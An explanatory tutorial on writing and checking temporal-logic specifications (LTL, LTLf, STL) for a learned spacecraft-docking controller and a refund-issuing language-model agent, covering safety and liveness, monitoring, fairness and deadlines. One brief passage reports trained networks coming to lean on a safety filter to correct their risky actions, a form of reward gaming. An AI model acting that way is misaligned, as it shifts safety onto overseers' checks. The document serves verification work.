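# Writing and checking temporal specifications for learned controllers and language models

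## Traces, temporal logic and learned systems

A temporal specification states precisely what a system must do over time, for example "the lift never moves with its doors open" or "every call for the lift is eventually answered". Since the late 1970s, computer scientists have written such requirements in temporal logic, a family of notations that adds a few terms about time to ordinary true-or-false logic. A program can then check a system against a requirement, either by monitoring the system as it runs or by proving that no possible run breaks the requirement.

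The early work dealt with hand-written programs. Many systems now contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. For example, a neural network can steer a simulated spacecraft, and a language model can run a customer-service desk with access to the payment system. Neither has a specific line of code that enforces a rule about speed or refunds, so someone has to write the rule separately and then check whether the trained system follows it. The rule in plain language is called a requirement, and a version precise enough to check is called a specification.

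### Traces and the four operators

An atomic proposition is a basic statement that is either true or false at a given moment, such as "a refund is issued". A trace is what one run of a system leaves behind, step by step. In the definition of Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024), in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations*, a state is simply the set of atomic propositions true at that moment, and a trace is a sequence of states. Here is a four-step trace from a customer-service agent that handles a refund:

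| Step | What happens | Propositions that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent looks up the order | open, lookup |
| 1 | The agent requests approval from a supervisor | open, asked |
| 2 | The supervisor approves | open, approved |
| 3 | The agent issues the refund | open, refund |

The proposition "open" means that the customer's case is open. Four operators turn propositions into claims about the whole trace. Each formula below is true at step 0:

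- G open, read "always open": the case is open now and at every later step.
- F refund, read "eventually refund": there is a refund now or at some later step, in this case step 3.
- X asked, read "next, asked": the agent requests approval at the very next step.
- ¬refund U approved, read "no refund until approved": approval comes at some step, and at every step before it there is no refund.

The sign ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and → means "if … then". All four temporal operators depend only on the current and later steps. F lookup is true at step 0 but false at step 1, because by then the lookup is in the past. Operators can also be nested. For example, G(asked → F approved) means that whenever the agent requests approval, approval eventually follows. With X in place of F, the formula still holds on this trace, but it would fail if the supervisor took one step longer to approve.

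Only X and U are strictly needed. Amjad and colleagues define X φ as holding on a trace if φ holds once the first state is dropped, and φ U ψ as holding if ψ holds at some step i and φ holds at every step before i. "Eventually φ" is then shorthand for "true until φ", and "always φ" for "not eventually not φ". U surprises people because φ U ψ is false if ψ never holds. If the supervisor never approves and the agent never refunds, ¬refund U approved is false, even though nobody has done anything wrong.

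### Why there are three logics

Linear temporal logic (LTL) exists to specify programs that are not supposed to stop. Before it, a program was correct if it took an input, halted, and returned the right output. Pnueli (1977) pointed out in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* that this definition leaves out operating systems, which normally do not halt. An operating system should respond to every request for as long as it runs. In LTL, this requirement is G(request → F grant), a formula about an infinite trace.

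Others had used explicit clock variables, but Pnueli thought they were too powerful and hid which facts about time a proof depends on. He used only G and F, and sorted properties by how many moments they relate. "This never goes wrong" needs one moment, and "this request gets a response" needs two. A fair queue, in which nobody who asks later gets served first, seems to need four. He left that aside, along with whether a response comes in ten milliseconds or ten seconds. Pnueli added the next operator in later work, after finding that the system built on "sometime" alone was inadequate for proving invariances, which are properties that hold throughout a run.

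LTLf uses the same notation as LTL but interprets it over finite traces. Researchers in automated planning and business-process modelling had long applied LTL to finite sequences of actions, with little discussion of what changes when they do. De Giacomo and Vardi worked out the differences in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. The last step has no next step, so X φ is false there whatever φ is. In the refund trace, "next, a refund" and "next, no refund" are both false at step 3. G F φ means that φ recurs forever on an infinite trace, but on a finite trace both it and F G φ mean only that φ holds at the last step. The request-and-response pattern G(ψ → F φ) still has a useful meaning on finite traces.

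LTLf assumes the trace is complete. A program watching a conversation in progress has only a prefix, the part so far, and Amjad and colleagues rightly distinguish the two cases. After step 2 of the refund trace, F refund is false if the conversation is over and undecided if it isn't.

Signal temporal logic, STL, exists because physical systems have real-valued quantities and real deadlines. Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced it, and a later overview by Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, sets out the steps that lead to it from LTL. Earlier real-time logics had already attached a time interval to "until". STL adds comparisons between a signal and a number. Leaving out its operators for the past, the grammar is short:

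φ ::= p | x ∘ c | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | φ U[a,b] φ

Here p is a proposition, x a signal, c a constant, ∘ a comparison such as < or ≥, and [a,b] an interval counted from the present moment. F[a,b] and G[a,b] follow from U as before. Maler and Ničković give an example from circuit design. A signal x must always stay below 6 in absolute value, and whenever a trigger switches on, x must within 600 time units drop below 1 and stay there for at least 300:

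G( |x| < 6 ∧ (trigger switches on → F[0,600] G[0,300] |x| < 1) )

The inner part means that |x| stays below 1 for a stretch of 300 units that starts within the next 600. STL can also give a formula a numerical value, called robustness, instead of true or false.

### A spacecraft that must dock

The first running example is a learned controller that docks one spacecraft with another. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a US Air Force Research Laboratory programme that trained neural networks on a series of such problems, all in simulation. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) studies a two-dimensional version, in which a 12-kilogram "deputy" has to reach a "chief" at the origin of the coordinates.

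At each step, the controller receives four numbers, the deputy's position and velocity in two directions, and returns a thrust between −1 and +1 newton for each direction. The equations of orbital motion turn that thrust into a new position and velocity, which go back into the network. The next state is f(x, π(x)), where x is the current state, π is the network and f is the physics. The trace is the sequence of states this feedback loop produces. Training produced only π. In the version that Mandal and colleagues set out to verify, π has two hidden layers of 20 neurons, with roughly 560 adjustable numbers in total.

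Those numbers come from reinforcement learning. The network acts in a simulator and receives a reward for behaviour its designers want, and an algorithm adjusts the network to increase that reward. But a network can receive a high reward while violating its specification. Hobbs and colleagues saw a version of this problem when they trained networks alongside a safety filter that corrects dangerous actions. The networks came to rely on the filter to take over in risky states unless the reward penalised each correction.

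The requirement in English is: the deputy must eventually dock, and it must never exceed the speed limit for its distance. In LTL:

F docked ∧ G ¬speeding

Mandal and colleagues supply the numbers. "Docked" means inside a circle one metre across, centred on the chief. The speed limit is 0.2 metres per second plus 0.002054 times the distance in metres, so about 0.41 at a hundred metres out and barely above 0.2 at the dock. With d for distance, v for speed and a deadline of T, the STL version is:

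F[0,T] (d ≤ 0.5) ∧ G[0,T] (v ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 d)

A network can dock reliably and still break the speed limit. Mandal and colleagues ran 4,000 random simulations for each of several network sizes. A network with two layers of 32 neurons docked every time but kept to the speed limit in only 5% of runs. One with two layers of 64 did both every time, while a larger one, with layers of 200, kept to the limit in 92% of runs. Even a perfect result covers only the simulated runs, so it doesn't prove that the network will always dock within the speed limit.

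A proof has to cover every starting point and usually every disturbance. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) write the next state as x + (F(x) + B u(x) + ε) δ, where F(x) is the natural motion (not the operator "eventually"), B u(x) is the effect of the network's output, and δ is the length of a step. The disturbance ε can be anything in an allowed set, so one state has many possible successors. They require every trajectory to reach the goal set within T steps and never enter an unsafe set, which has the same form as the docking formula.

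### An agent that issues refunds

The second running example is the agent from the four-step trace. In an agent, some of the text that the language model produces takes the form of tool calls, which are structured requests to outside programs, such as "issue a refund of 40 dollars on this order". The program runs the request and returns a result, which is added to the conversation before the model produces its next piece of text. The trace is the sequence of calls and their results.

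*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, formalises this in much the same way. A plan is a finite sequence of tool actions, each paired with the state just before it, and the atomic propositions are statements about those actions and states. Because a plan is finite, the survey interprets formulas over it in LTLf. Someone still has to decide what each proposition means. If the payment system rejects a refund call, "refund" is false at that step for a rule about money leaving the account, but true for a rule about what the agent attempts.

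The requirement in English is: the agent must not issue a refund before a supervisor has approved it. The obvious translation is ¬refund U approved, and it is wrong for the reason already given, since it also condemns every conversation in which no approval ever comes. The repaired formula is:

(¬refund U approved) ∨ G ¬refund

After training, the docking network in this setup always gives the same thrust for the same state, and a few equations describe the physics around it. The agent is harder to predict because its language model picks words partly at random, so the same complaint can lead to different calls, and no equations describe how customers behave.

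### Validation and verification

Verification means checking that a system satisfies a specification, while validation means checking that the specification matches what its authors meant. Validation is easy to skip because a successful proof looks just as impressive even if the formula is wrong.

The docking formula, F docked, holds as soon as the deputy enters the circle, so a craft that drifts in at the permitted 0.2 metres per second and out of the other side satisfies it. That may be fine if a latch closes on contact. If the deputy has to stay put, the formula should have been F G docked, and a verifier would have proved the weaker formula without flagging the difference.

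The refund formula has a more serious flaw. Once the supervisor has approved one refund, the "until" is permanently satisfied, and the agent can issue more refunds without approval. If each refund is meant to need its own approval, the natural repair is to start waiting again after each refund. With Wait standing for the formula above, the repaired formula is Wait ∧ G(refund → X Wait). In LTLf, this rejects the valid trace in the table, because the refund falls on the last step, where any formula that begins with X is false. Replacing X Wait with ¬X ¬Wait, which means "if there is a next step, Wait holds there", fixes this. Few people would spot the error in the first repair by reading the formula, but running it on one good trace shows it immediately.

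Even experts make mistakes with "until". When De Giacomo and Vardi introduce it in English, they swap the two halves of the formal definition they give shortly afterwards. The meaning of φ U ψ also varies between papers. LTL doesn't require φ to hold at the moment ψ becomes true, but the STL definition used in *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (Melani, Bartocci and Chiari, 2025) does. The formula "not docked until docked" is therefore sensible in LTL but can never be true under that STL definition.

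Language models can now do this translation, but they often get the meaning wrong. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues report, between 24.8% and 34.2% of machine translations from English had the right meaning. Those translations were into PDDL, a language for planning problems, so the exact rate may not carry over to temporal logic. Machine translations are mostly well-formed even when their meaning is wrong, so syntax checkers and verifiers accept them, and the engineer can end up with a proof of the wrong property.

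Sometimes a set of requirements is wrong as a whole while each member looks fine. Melani and colleagues give a pair from a railway system, about an angle a measured at discrete time steps:

G[3,50] F[5,20] (a ≥ 80)

G[10,60] (a ≥ 80 → G[20,40] (a < 60))

The first means that from every step between 3 and 50, the angle reaches 80 at some point 5 to 20 steps later. The second means that whenever the angle is at 80 or more between steps 10 and 60, it must stay below 60 from 20 to 40 steps later. The first, applied at step 5, requires the angle to reach 80 at some step s between 10 and 25. The second then requires the angle to stay below 60 from s+20 to s+40. But the first, applied at step s+15, requires a value of 80 or more between s+20 and s+35. No signal satisfies both, so a verifier would fail every controller, and retraining would not help.

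## Safety and liveness: what a finite run can show

Every test, simulation and log file is finite, but many temporal formulas describe runs that never stop. Whether a finite run can settle such a formula depends on what kind of claim the formula makes. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, named the two basic kinds. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must eventually happen.

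### Bad prefixes

Those descriptions leave some cases unclear. "The craft docks within ten minutes" is a safety property, even though it requires a good event. The exact definitions use prefixes. A prefix is bad for a property if every possible continuation violates the property.

- P is a safety property if every trace that violates P has a bad prefix.
- P is a liveness property if P has no bad prefixes, so every finite prefix has some continuation that satisfies P.

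The formal definition of liveness comes from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*.

The speed rule G ¬speeding is a safety property, because the first step above the limit makes the log a bad prefix. The rule against refunds before approval is also a safety property, although a refund violates it only if no approval came earlier. F docked is a liveness property, because the craft could still dock after any finite log. Adding a ten-minute deadline makes this requirement testable, because a ten-minute log without docking is then a bad prefix.

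The only property that is both a safety and a liveness property is the trivial one that every trace satisfies. Every violation of a safety property has a bad prefix, and a liveness property has no bad prefixes, so no trace can violate a property that is both.

### Splitting a property in two

Many formulas, such as ¬refund U approved, are neither safety nor liveness properties. A finite log can show a refund before approval, but it cannot show that approval never comes. However, Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) give a new, computer-checked proof in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*.

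*Probably Safe or Live* (2014) gives a direct way to split a property into a safety part and a liveness part, for systems with random behaviour. For a property P, the safety part C is the set of traces that have no bad prefix for P. The liveness part L consists of every trace in P plus every trace outside C. The traces in both C and L are exactly the traces in P. L has no bad prefixes, because every finite prefix has a continuation in L. If the prefix isn't bad for P, it has a continuation in P, and so in L. If it is bad for P, all its continuations are outside C, and so in L.

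For x U y, the safety part is "x holds until y comes, or x holds forever". The liveness part is "y eventually comes, or x fails before it does". The safety part already rules out x failing first, so the split simplifies to:

x U y = ((x U y) ∨ G x) ∧ F y

If x is ¬refund and y is approved, the safety part is the repaired refund formula, (¬refund U approved) ∨ G ¬refund, and the liveness part is F approved. The obvious translation of the refund rule was wrong because it included this liveness requirement, which nobody had asked for and which the agent cannot meet without the supervisor.

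*Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (2023) extends the theorem to properties that give each trace a number, such as a response time, instead of true or false. The value of the property is then the smaller of a safety value and a liveness value. The paper also repeats a less familiar result of Alpern and Schneider's: if there are at least two possible states, every property is the conjunction of two liveness properties. For the speed rule, one such pair is:

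(G ¬speeding ∨ F G docked) ∧ (G ¬speeding ∨ F G ¬docked)

A craft that has broken the speed limit can still satisfy the left half of the conjunction by eventually docking for good, or the right half by eventually staying away for good, but it can't do both. A log with one speeding step therefore refutes the conjunction, even though no finite log refutes either half alone. An engineer who checks each formula in a specification separately can miss a violation that checking them together would catch.

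### What a log can confirm or refute

| Formula | Can a finite log confirm it? | Can a finite log refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬speeding | Never | Whenever it is false |
| F docked | Whenever it is true | Never |
| ¬refund U approved | Whenever it is true | Only if a refund comes first |
| G(complaint → F reply) | Never | Never |
| Docked within ten minutes | Whenever it is true | Whenever it is false |

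No log, however long, can refute "the craft eventually docks". If testers report that a network failed to dock in 3% of runs, they must have used a time limit or some knowledge beyond the log, whether or not they mention it.

Extra knowledge can help because the definition of a bad prefix allows any continuation, including ones that physics rules out. If the log ends with an empty fuel tank and the craft drifting away, the equations of motion may be enough to show that it will never dock. A repeated state can also show this. The docking network has no randomness, so in a simulation without disturbances, a craft that returns to exactly an earlier state without having docked will repeat the same loop forever and never dock. Neither argument applies to the refund agent and its customers.

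### Four verdicts for a system that is still running

Runtime verification means checking a formula while the system runs. A cautious monitor answers "true" if every continuation of the run so far satisfies the formula, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "unknown" otherwise. For "every complaint eventually gets a reply", or G(complaint → F reply), the answer is always "unknown", because any finite run could continue with a reply at every step, which satisfies the formula, or with complaints and no replies, which violates it. Amjad and colleagues conclude that no such monitor will ever be useful for this formula.

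Definitions of "monitorable" vary in strength. The weakest requires only that some prefix gets a definite answer. A stronger one, from Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, requires that a definite answer remain possible after every prefix. The strongest requires that every trace eventually get one. F docked ("the craft eventually docks") meets the Bauer definition because the craft can still dock after any prefix, which would satisfy the property. So a property can count as monitorable even though no monitor could detect a violation of it.

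Bauer and colleagues proposed splitting "unknown" in two, according to what the verdict would be if the run stopped now. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, define the resulting four verdicts for runs that will end at some unknown point:

- Permanently satisfied: the formula is true of the trace so far, and of every extension.
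- Currently satisfied: it is true of the trace so far, but some extension violates it.
- Currently violated: it is false of the trace so far, but some extension satisfies it.
- Permanently violated: it is false of the trace so far, and of every extension.

De Giacomo and colleagues compute these labels by translating the formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads the trace one step at a time. The formula is true if the trace ends in one of the machine's accepting states. An accepting state is labeled "permanently satisfied" if the machine can reach only accepting states from it, and "currently satisfied" otherwise. The labels for violation work the same way, with non-accepting states in place of accepting ones.

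The machine for the complaint rule needs two states, "nothing owed" and "reply owed". A conversation starts in "nothing owed", where the rule is currently satisfied. A complaint without an immediate reply moves the machine to "reply owed", where the rule is currently violated. The machine stays there while the agent looks up the order, and returns to "nothing owed" when the agent replies. Since the machine can always move between the two states, neither permanent verdict appears until the conversation ends. Monitors for language-model agents treat a rule in the "reply owed" state as a pending obligation.

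Several rules together can produce a permanent verdict before any one of them does. De Giacomo and colleagues give the example of a booking process in which every payment must lead to a ticket, and a customer can't both get a ticket and cancel. In their example, the customer pays, accepts the regulations and then cancels:

| Event | Payment leads to a ticket | Never both ticket and cancellation | All rules together |
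|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Currently satisfied | Currently satisfied | Currently satisfied |
| Pay | Currently violated | Currently satisfied | Currently violated |
| Accept regulations | Currently violated | Currently satisfied | Currently violated |
| Cancel | Currently violated | Currently satisfied | Permanently violated |
| End | Permanently violated | Permanently satisfied | Permanently violated |

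After the cancellation, the process will break a rule whether or not the customer gets a ticket. A monitor that checks all the rules together detects this immediately, while monitors that check each rule separately detect nothing until the process ends.

The "current" verdicts are less trustworthy than the permanent ones. Amjad and colleagues give the example of a light that switches on and off forever. The formula G F on, "the light is on infinitely often", is true of this light, but the verdict flips at every step because it depends only on the last state in the log. The complaint rule has the same weakness, since an agent about to reply and one that will never reply both get "currently violated". In 2024, Amjad and colleagues suggested separating out the parts of a property that a monitor can decide and monitoring those. That would help with "until", but not with the complaint rule, which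 is a pure liveness property and has no safety part worth monitoring.

### Traces that end, and traces that a time limit cuts off

A formula that sets no deadline on infinite traces can set one on finite traces. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki, 2022) gives the example that every reviewer reaches a moment after which all their submissions will eventually get an evaluation. On an infinite trace, each evaluation can come arbitrarily late. On a finite trace, the formula means that every submission assigned to the reviewer at the last step has its evaluation at that step. Some formulas, such as "there is always a next step", are true on every infinite trace and false on every finite one.

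Liveness properties can be tested on a finite trace if the trace is treated as complete. For example, an agent that must eventually reply to every complaint has broken that rule if the conversation ends with a complaint unanswered.

That reasoning holds only if the run has really ended. In reinforcement learning, a simulator often stops an episode after a fixed number of steps, whatever the craft is doing. Suppose it stops when the craft is ten metres out and closing at 0.2 metres per second, less than a minute from docking. LTLf treats the log as complete, so F docked is false, just as it would be for a craft drifting off into space. Stopping early can also make a formula true when a longer run would make it false. G ¬speeding is true even if the craft would have broken the limit one step later. F G docked, which should mean that the craft docks and stays docked, is true if the craft happens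 to be passing through the docking circle when the episode stops.

A shorter time limit therefore makes a controller look worse on liveness and better on safety, so comparing controllers with different limits can be misleading. Using the final verdict as the reward can also harm training, because the same position and velocity can earn different rewards depending on how much time is left. The docking network receives only position and velocity, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

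The simplest remedy is to record why each trace stopped. If the task ended, LTLf applies. If the simulator ran out of steps, the log is only a prefix, and F docked should count as undecided. If the time limit matters to the mission, the requirement should include it.

### Fairness and the environment

Most liveness claims are false as first written, because something outside the system can block the good event forever. "Every complaint eventually gets resolved" fails if the supervisor never answers, however well the agent behaves. The usual solution is to state what the environment must do and make the requirement conditional on it:

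G(asked → F answered) → G(complaint → F resolved)

In words: if every request to the supervisor eventually gets an answer, then every complaint eventually gets resolved.

Fairness assumptions are a common type of environment assumption. They rule out runs in which something never gets its turn. For an agent that keeps trying to use a payment system, the standard versions are:

- Unconditional fairness: payments go through infinitely often.
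- Strong fairness: if the system is available infinitely often, payments go through infinitely often.
- Weak fairness: if the system is available without interruption from some point on, payments go through infinitely often.

The choice between weak and strong fairness matters if the payment system keeps going down and coming back up. Strong fairness then guarantees that payments go through, but weak fairness doesn't, because the system never stays up permanently.

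Fairness assumptions almost never help with safety. If a run violates a safety property, some finite prefix of the run already shows the violation. Assuming fairness rules out none of these prefixes, as long as every prefix has a fair continuation.

A badly chosen assumption can let the system satisfy the specification without doing what the engineer wanted. Suppose the engineer assumes G F answered, "the supervisor answers infinitely often", but the supervisor only answers when asked. An agent that never asks makes the assumption false and the whole conditional true, so it can ignore every complaint. If the engineer instead assumes G(asked → F answered), "whenever the supervisor is asked, it eventually answers", an agent that never asks leaves the assumption true and still has to resolve the complaints.

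Randomness sometimes makes a fairness assumption unnecessary. If an agent retries a failed payment with a probability of at least 1% at every step, it will eventually retry with probability 1. This guarantee can fail if the probability has no fixed minimum above zero. For example, if it is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, the chance that the agent never retries is one half. A language model's probabilities depend on the whole conversation so far, so they may have no such minimum.

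### Learning from finitely many samples

Finite evidence also limits training. Some researchers replace the hand-made reward with an LTL formula and train a policy (a rule for choosing actions) to maximize the probability of satisfying it. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that for most formulas, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy from a finite number of samples.

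This guarantee is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The user picks two small numbers, ε and δ. In every environment with finitely many states and actions, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

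A simplified version of the argument uses two states, "fine" and "crashed", and two buttons. One button is harmless, and the other causes a permanent crash with probability p each time the learner presses it. The formula is G ¬crashed. Pressing only the harmless button satisfies it with probability 1. Pressing only the dangerous one eventually causes a crash, however small p is, so it satisfies the formula with probability 0. The learner doesn't know which button is which, but it may experiment N times, with a reset after any crash, before it commits to a policy.

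If no crash happens during the experiments, the learner has no evidence about which button is dangerous and can only guess. The chance of seeing no crash is at least (1 − p)^N, and a guess is wrong at least half the time in one of the two possible arrangements. To keep the chance of failure below δ, the learner therefore needs:

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.05, that is about 2,300 samples if p is one in a thousand, and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since p is unknown and can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough. Yang and colleagues get the same bound for "eventually reach the good end state" from a slightly larger example, with a start state and two end states.

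Yang and colleagues then extend the bound to every formula that a finite prefix can't always settle. Any such formula has an infinite trace whose verdict could still change at any point. For G ¬crashed, this is a trace in which the system never crashes but always could. They build a pair of environments around that trace, in which satisfying the formula is exactly as hard as finding the right button. They also ran several published algorithms on problems of this kind, with p between 0.1 and 0.001 in their main example. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a nearly optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

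Some formulas have a fixed horizon H, meaning that the first H steps always settle the verdict. Examples are "the craft docks within 600 steps" and a ∧ X a, which means "a holds now and at the next step". Yang and colleagues call such formulas finitary. These are the formulas that are monitorable in the strongest sense, because every trace eventually gets a definite verdict. A deadline isn't always enough to make a formula finitary. "Every complaint gets a reply within five steps" has a deadline, but the rule applies forever, so no fixed number of steps can confirm it. It becomes finitary if the conversation also has a maximum length.

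The theorem is about guarantees that hold in every environment. It means that nobody can derive such a guarantee for an unbounded formula from the number of training samples alone. Training can still succeed in a particular environment, so the docking networks that reached the dock in all 4,000 simulations don't contradict the theorem. Yang and colleagues note that Alur and colleagues independently proved a weaker version in 2021.

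Yang and colleagues describe four ways around the problem. One is to use only finitary formulas. Another is to accept a best effort. An algorithm by Ashok and colleagues returns a policy together with the best ε it can prove, though that can be 1, which guarantees nothing. A third is to have the engineer state a minimum for every non-zero transition probability, as in work by Brázdil and colleagues. Then p can no longer be arbitrarily small, and a guarantee becomes possible. In the button example, though, the engineer would have to know in advance how small the probability of a crash could be.

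The fourth is to change what the formula means, for example by giving less weight to events further in the future. Ordinary discounted rewards are learnable with PAC guarantees, and Yang and colleagues conjecture that some relaxed versions of LTL are too. But the guarantee would then apply to the relaxed formula, and a policy that is nearly optimal for it may do badly on the original.

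## Bounded response: triggers, deadlines and clocks

Most deadlines start from an event. A customer who complains should get a reply within the hour, and a car that gets too close to the one ahead should drop back within a few seconds. Rules of this kind have the form

G(trigger → F[0,d] response)

and go by the name of bounded response: whenever the trigger is true, the response is true at that moment or at most d time units later. For a car with a learned controller, one such rule is "whenever the gap to the car ahead is below 10 m, it reaches 15 m within 3 s":

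G(gap < 10 → F[0,3] gap ≥ 15)

Without its deadline, a bounded-response rule is a liveness property, like the rule that every complaint eventually gets a reply. *Temporal Specification and Verification of Real-Time Systems* (Henzinger, 1991) shows that the deadline makes it a safety property. If a trace violates the rule, then at some time T the trigger was true and no response came by T + d. The clock eventually passes T + d, and the log up to that point is a bad prefix because no later event can put a response in the missed window.

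The argument assumes that the clock eventually passes T + d. If timestamps could stay at zero forever, or increase through ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on without reaching 1, the deadline might never arrive and no finite log would refute the rule. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) therefore defines safety and liveness relative to a condition such as the progress of time. This lets engineers write the requirement in its natural form, as something good that must happen, and prove it with the simpler methods that work for safety.

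Bounded response has a counterpart that Henzinger calls bounded invariance, which requires that an event not happen for at least a given time after the trigger. If both rules use the same event and the same time, the event's first occurrence after the trigger must come exactly when that time has passed.

### Choosing the deadline

Someone has to justify the deadline d, and physics often gives a lower limit. If two cars travel at the same speed, 9 m apart, and the car ahead holds its speed, braking at a constant rate a for t seconds widens the gap by ½at². Gaining the missing 6 m therefore takes 1.3 m/s² of braking over 3 s, 3 m/s² over 2 s, or 12 m/s² over 1 s, which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver. The upper limit depends on how long a short gap is tolerable, which is a judgement about traffic that logic can't supply. A faster computer rarely helps because, as Henzinger points out,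 the most important real-time systems work in surroundings whose speed nobody controls.

A missed deadline is also final. If the gap takes 3.1 s to reach 15 m, the formula is false for the rest of the run, just as it would be if the car tailgated for another hour. Training that rewards only satisfying the formula therefore gives no reward for a late recovery. Adding a second rule with a longer deadline, or no deadline, fixes this.

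### Deadlines in a vehicle regulation

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed on motorways at up to 130 km/h. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand". If the driver doesn't respond, it performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which brings the car to a stop.

Under the regulation, the system must escalate the demand within 4 s of issuing it. The demand ends when the driver takes over or the manoeuvre begins, so a faithful formula needs a way out:

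G(demand starts → F[0,4] (escalated ∨ demand ends))

With F[0,4] escalated alone, a car would fail if its driver took the wheel after two seconds.

The manoeuvre itself must start "earliest 10 s after the start of the transition demand", although the system may start it immediately after a severe failure. This bounded invariance requirement guarantees the driver some time to react. The paragraph gives no latest time, so on its own it makes the start of the manoeuvre a liveness requirement, and no log could prove that a car violated it. Other paragraphs partly limit the delay. Before a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the system must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop in time if nobody takes over. For an unplanned event, such as a load falling off a truck, it must issue the demand on detection, and only general duties, such as avoiding unreasonable risk, limit the wait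 after that.

Deadlines in a chain add up, and an engineer who reviews each one separately could easily miss the total. The system must deem the driver unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking or head movement, have shown in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. Once it deems the driver unavailable, it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand. If a driver loses consciousness, the rules therefore allow up to 45 seconds before the demand, and the manoeuvre normally can't start until ten seconds after that. At 130 km/h, a car covers about two kilometres in those 55 seconds.

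A proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) may soon exempt lane keeping systems from the regulation if they are approved under a separate UN regulation on automated driving systems.

### When does a trigger count?

A level trigger counts at every moment it is true, and an edge trigger only at the moment it becomes true. G(trigger → F[0,d] response) uses a level trigger. The edge version is:

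G((¬trigger ∧ X trigger) → X F[0,d] response)

It needs an extra clause for a trigger that is already true when the trace begins.

The rule "when a customer's case is open, the agent sends an update within 24 hours" can require very different behavior depending on the trigger. With a level trigger, every moment of an open case starts its own countdown, so the agent has to send an update at least once every 24 hours until the case closes. With an edge trigger, only the opening of the case starts a countdown, so one update is enough even if the case stays open for a month. In the UN regulation, the countdown begins at "the start" of the transition demand, which is an edge.

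The choice makes no difference for the gap rule. The gap can't be below 10 m and at least 15 m at once, so a response can only come after the trigger has switched off. If it comes within 3 s of the moment the gap first dropped below 10 m, it also comes within 3 s of every later moment in that stretch below 10 m. The same holds for any rule whose trigger and response can't be true at the same time, so an author who checks this first may not need to choose.

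Another choice is whether one response can answer several triggers. In the standard formula, it can. If complaints arrive at minutes 0 and 4 and the agent sends a single reply at minute 5, both complaints have a reply within ten minutes, even if the reply addresses only one of them. A reply sent at the moment a complaint arrives also counts, because F[0,d] includes the present. If each complaint needs its own reply, the propositions must carry identifiers, as in G(complaint 17 → F[0,d] reply to 17), with one rule per complaint. An unlimited number of complaints requires a logic that can quantify over them.

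Then there is the trigger that lapses before the response comes. Suppose the gap drops to 9 m for a moment and returns to 11 m. The standard formula still requires 15 m by the original deadline. If the danger has passed, the author may prefer to cancel the obligation:

G(gap < 10 → F[0,3] (gap ≥ 15 ∨ gap ≥ 10))

But "gap ≥ 15" is redundant, because any gap of at least 15 m is also at least 10 m. The rule has become "the gap never stays below 10 m for more than 3 s", and a car can satisfy it by staying at 10.1 m forever. For any rule whose response can't occur while the trigger is true, cancelling when the trigger lapses removes the response from the requirement.

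A specification can also ignore short triggers. The UN regulation requires a transition demand when the driver has been out of the seat for more than one second, so a bump in the road doesn't set one off. The formula G(G[0,h] trigger → F[h,h+d] response) requires a response within d seconds after the trigger has lasted h seconds. The more obvious F[0,d] starts the countdown when the trigger begins, so if d is shorter than h, the system has to respond before it is clear whether the trigger will last.

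### Seconds, steps, actions or tokens

The number d also needs a unit. Physical requirements are usually in seconds, while a digital controller works in steps. At ten steps per second, 3 s is 30 steps. If an engineer later doubles the controller's rate but leaves F[0,30] in place, the deadline silently shrinks to 1.5 s. Smaller steps also make formulas harder to check. A common way to look for contradictions gives each signal a separate variable at every step, so the number of variables grows with the length of the time intervals, as Melani and colleagues point out. Their method saves work by skipping steps that add no new constraint.

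Even for a car, a deadline in metres may be closer to what the specification's author means than one in seconds if the hazard is a fixed object on the road. In ten seconds, a car travels 167 m at 60 km/h, the limit in the original text of the UN regulation, and 361 m at 130 km/h, the current limit.

For a language-model agent, the natural step is an action. The rule "Request approval within three tool calls of finding a suspicious order" limits how much the agent can do before somebody checks, but not how long the customer waits, since one call may take a tenth of a second and the next two days. Dantas and colleagues define plans without a separate timestamp, so a rule in seconds needs a state that records the time.

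Counting actions can also break Henzinger's assumption that time progresses. If the agent hangs while waiting for a tool, the count stops, the deadline never arrives, and the monitor reports the obligation as pending forever. Counting tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, has the same weakness. Token counts are useful for limiting how much a model writes before it acts, but different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so a deadline in tokens may not carry over to a new model.

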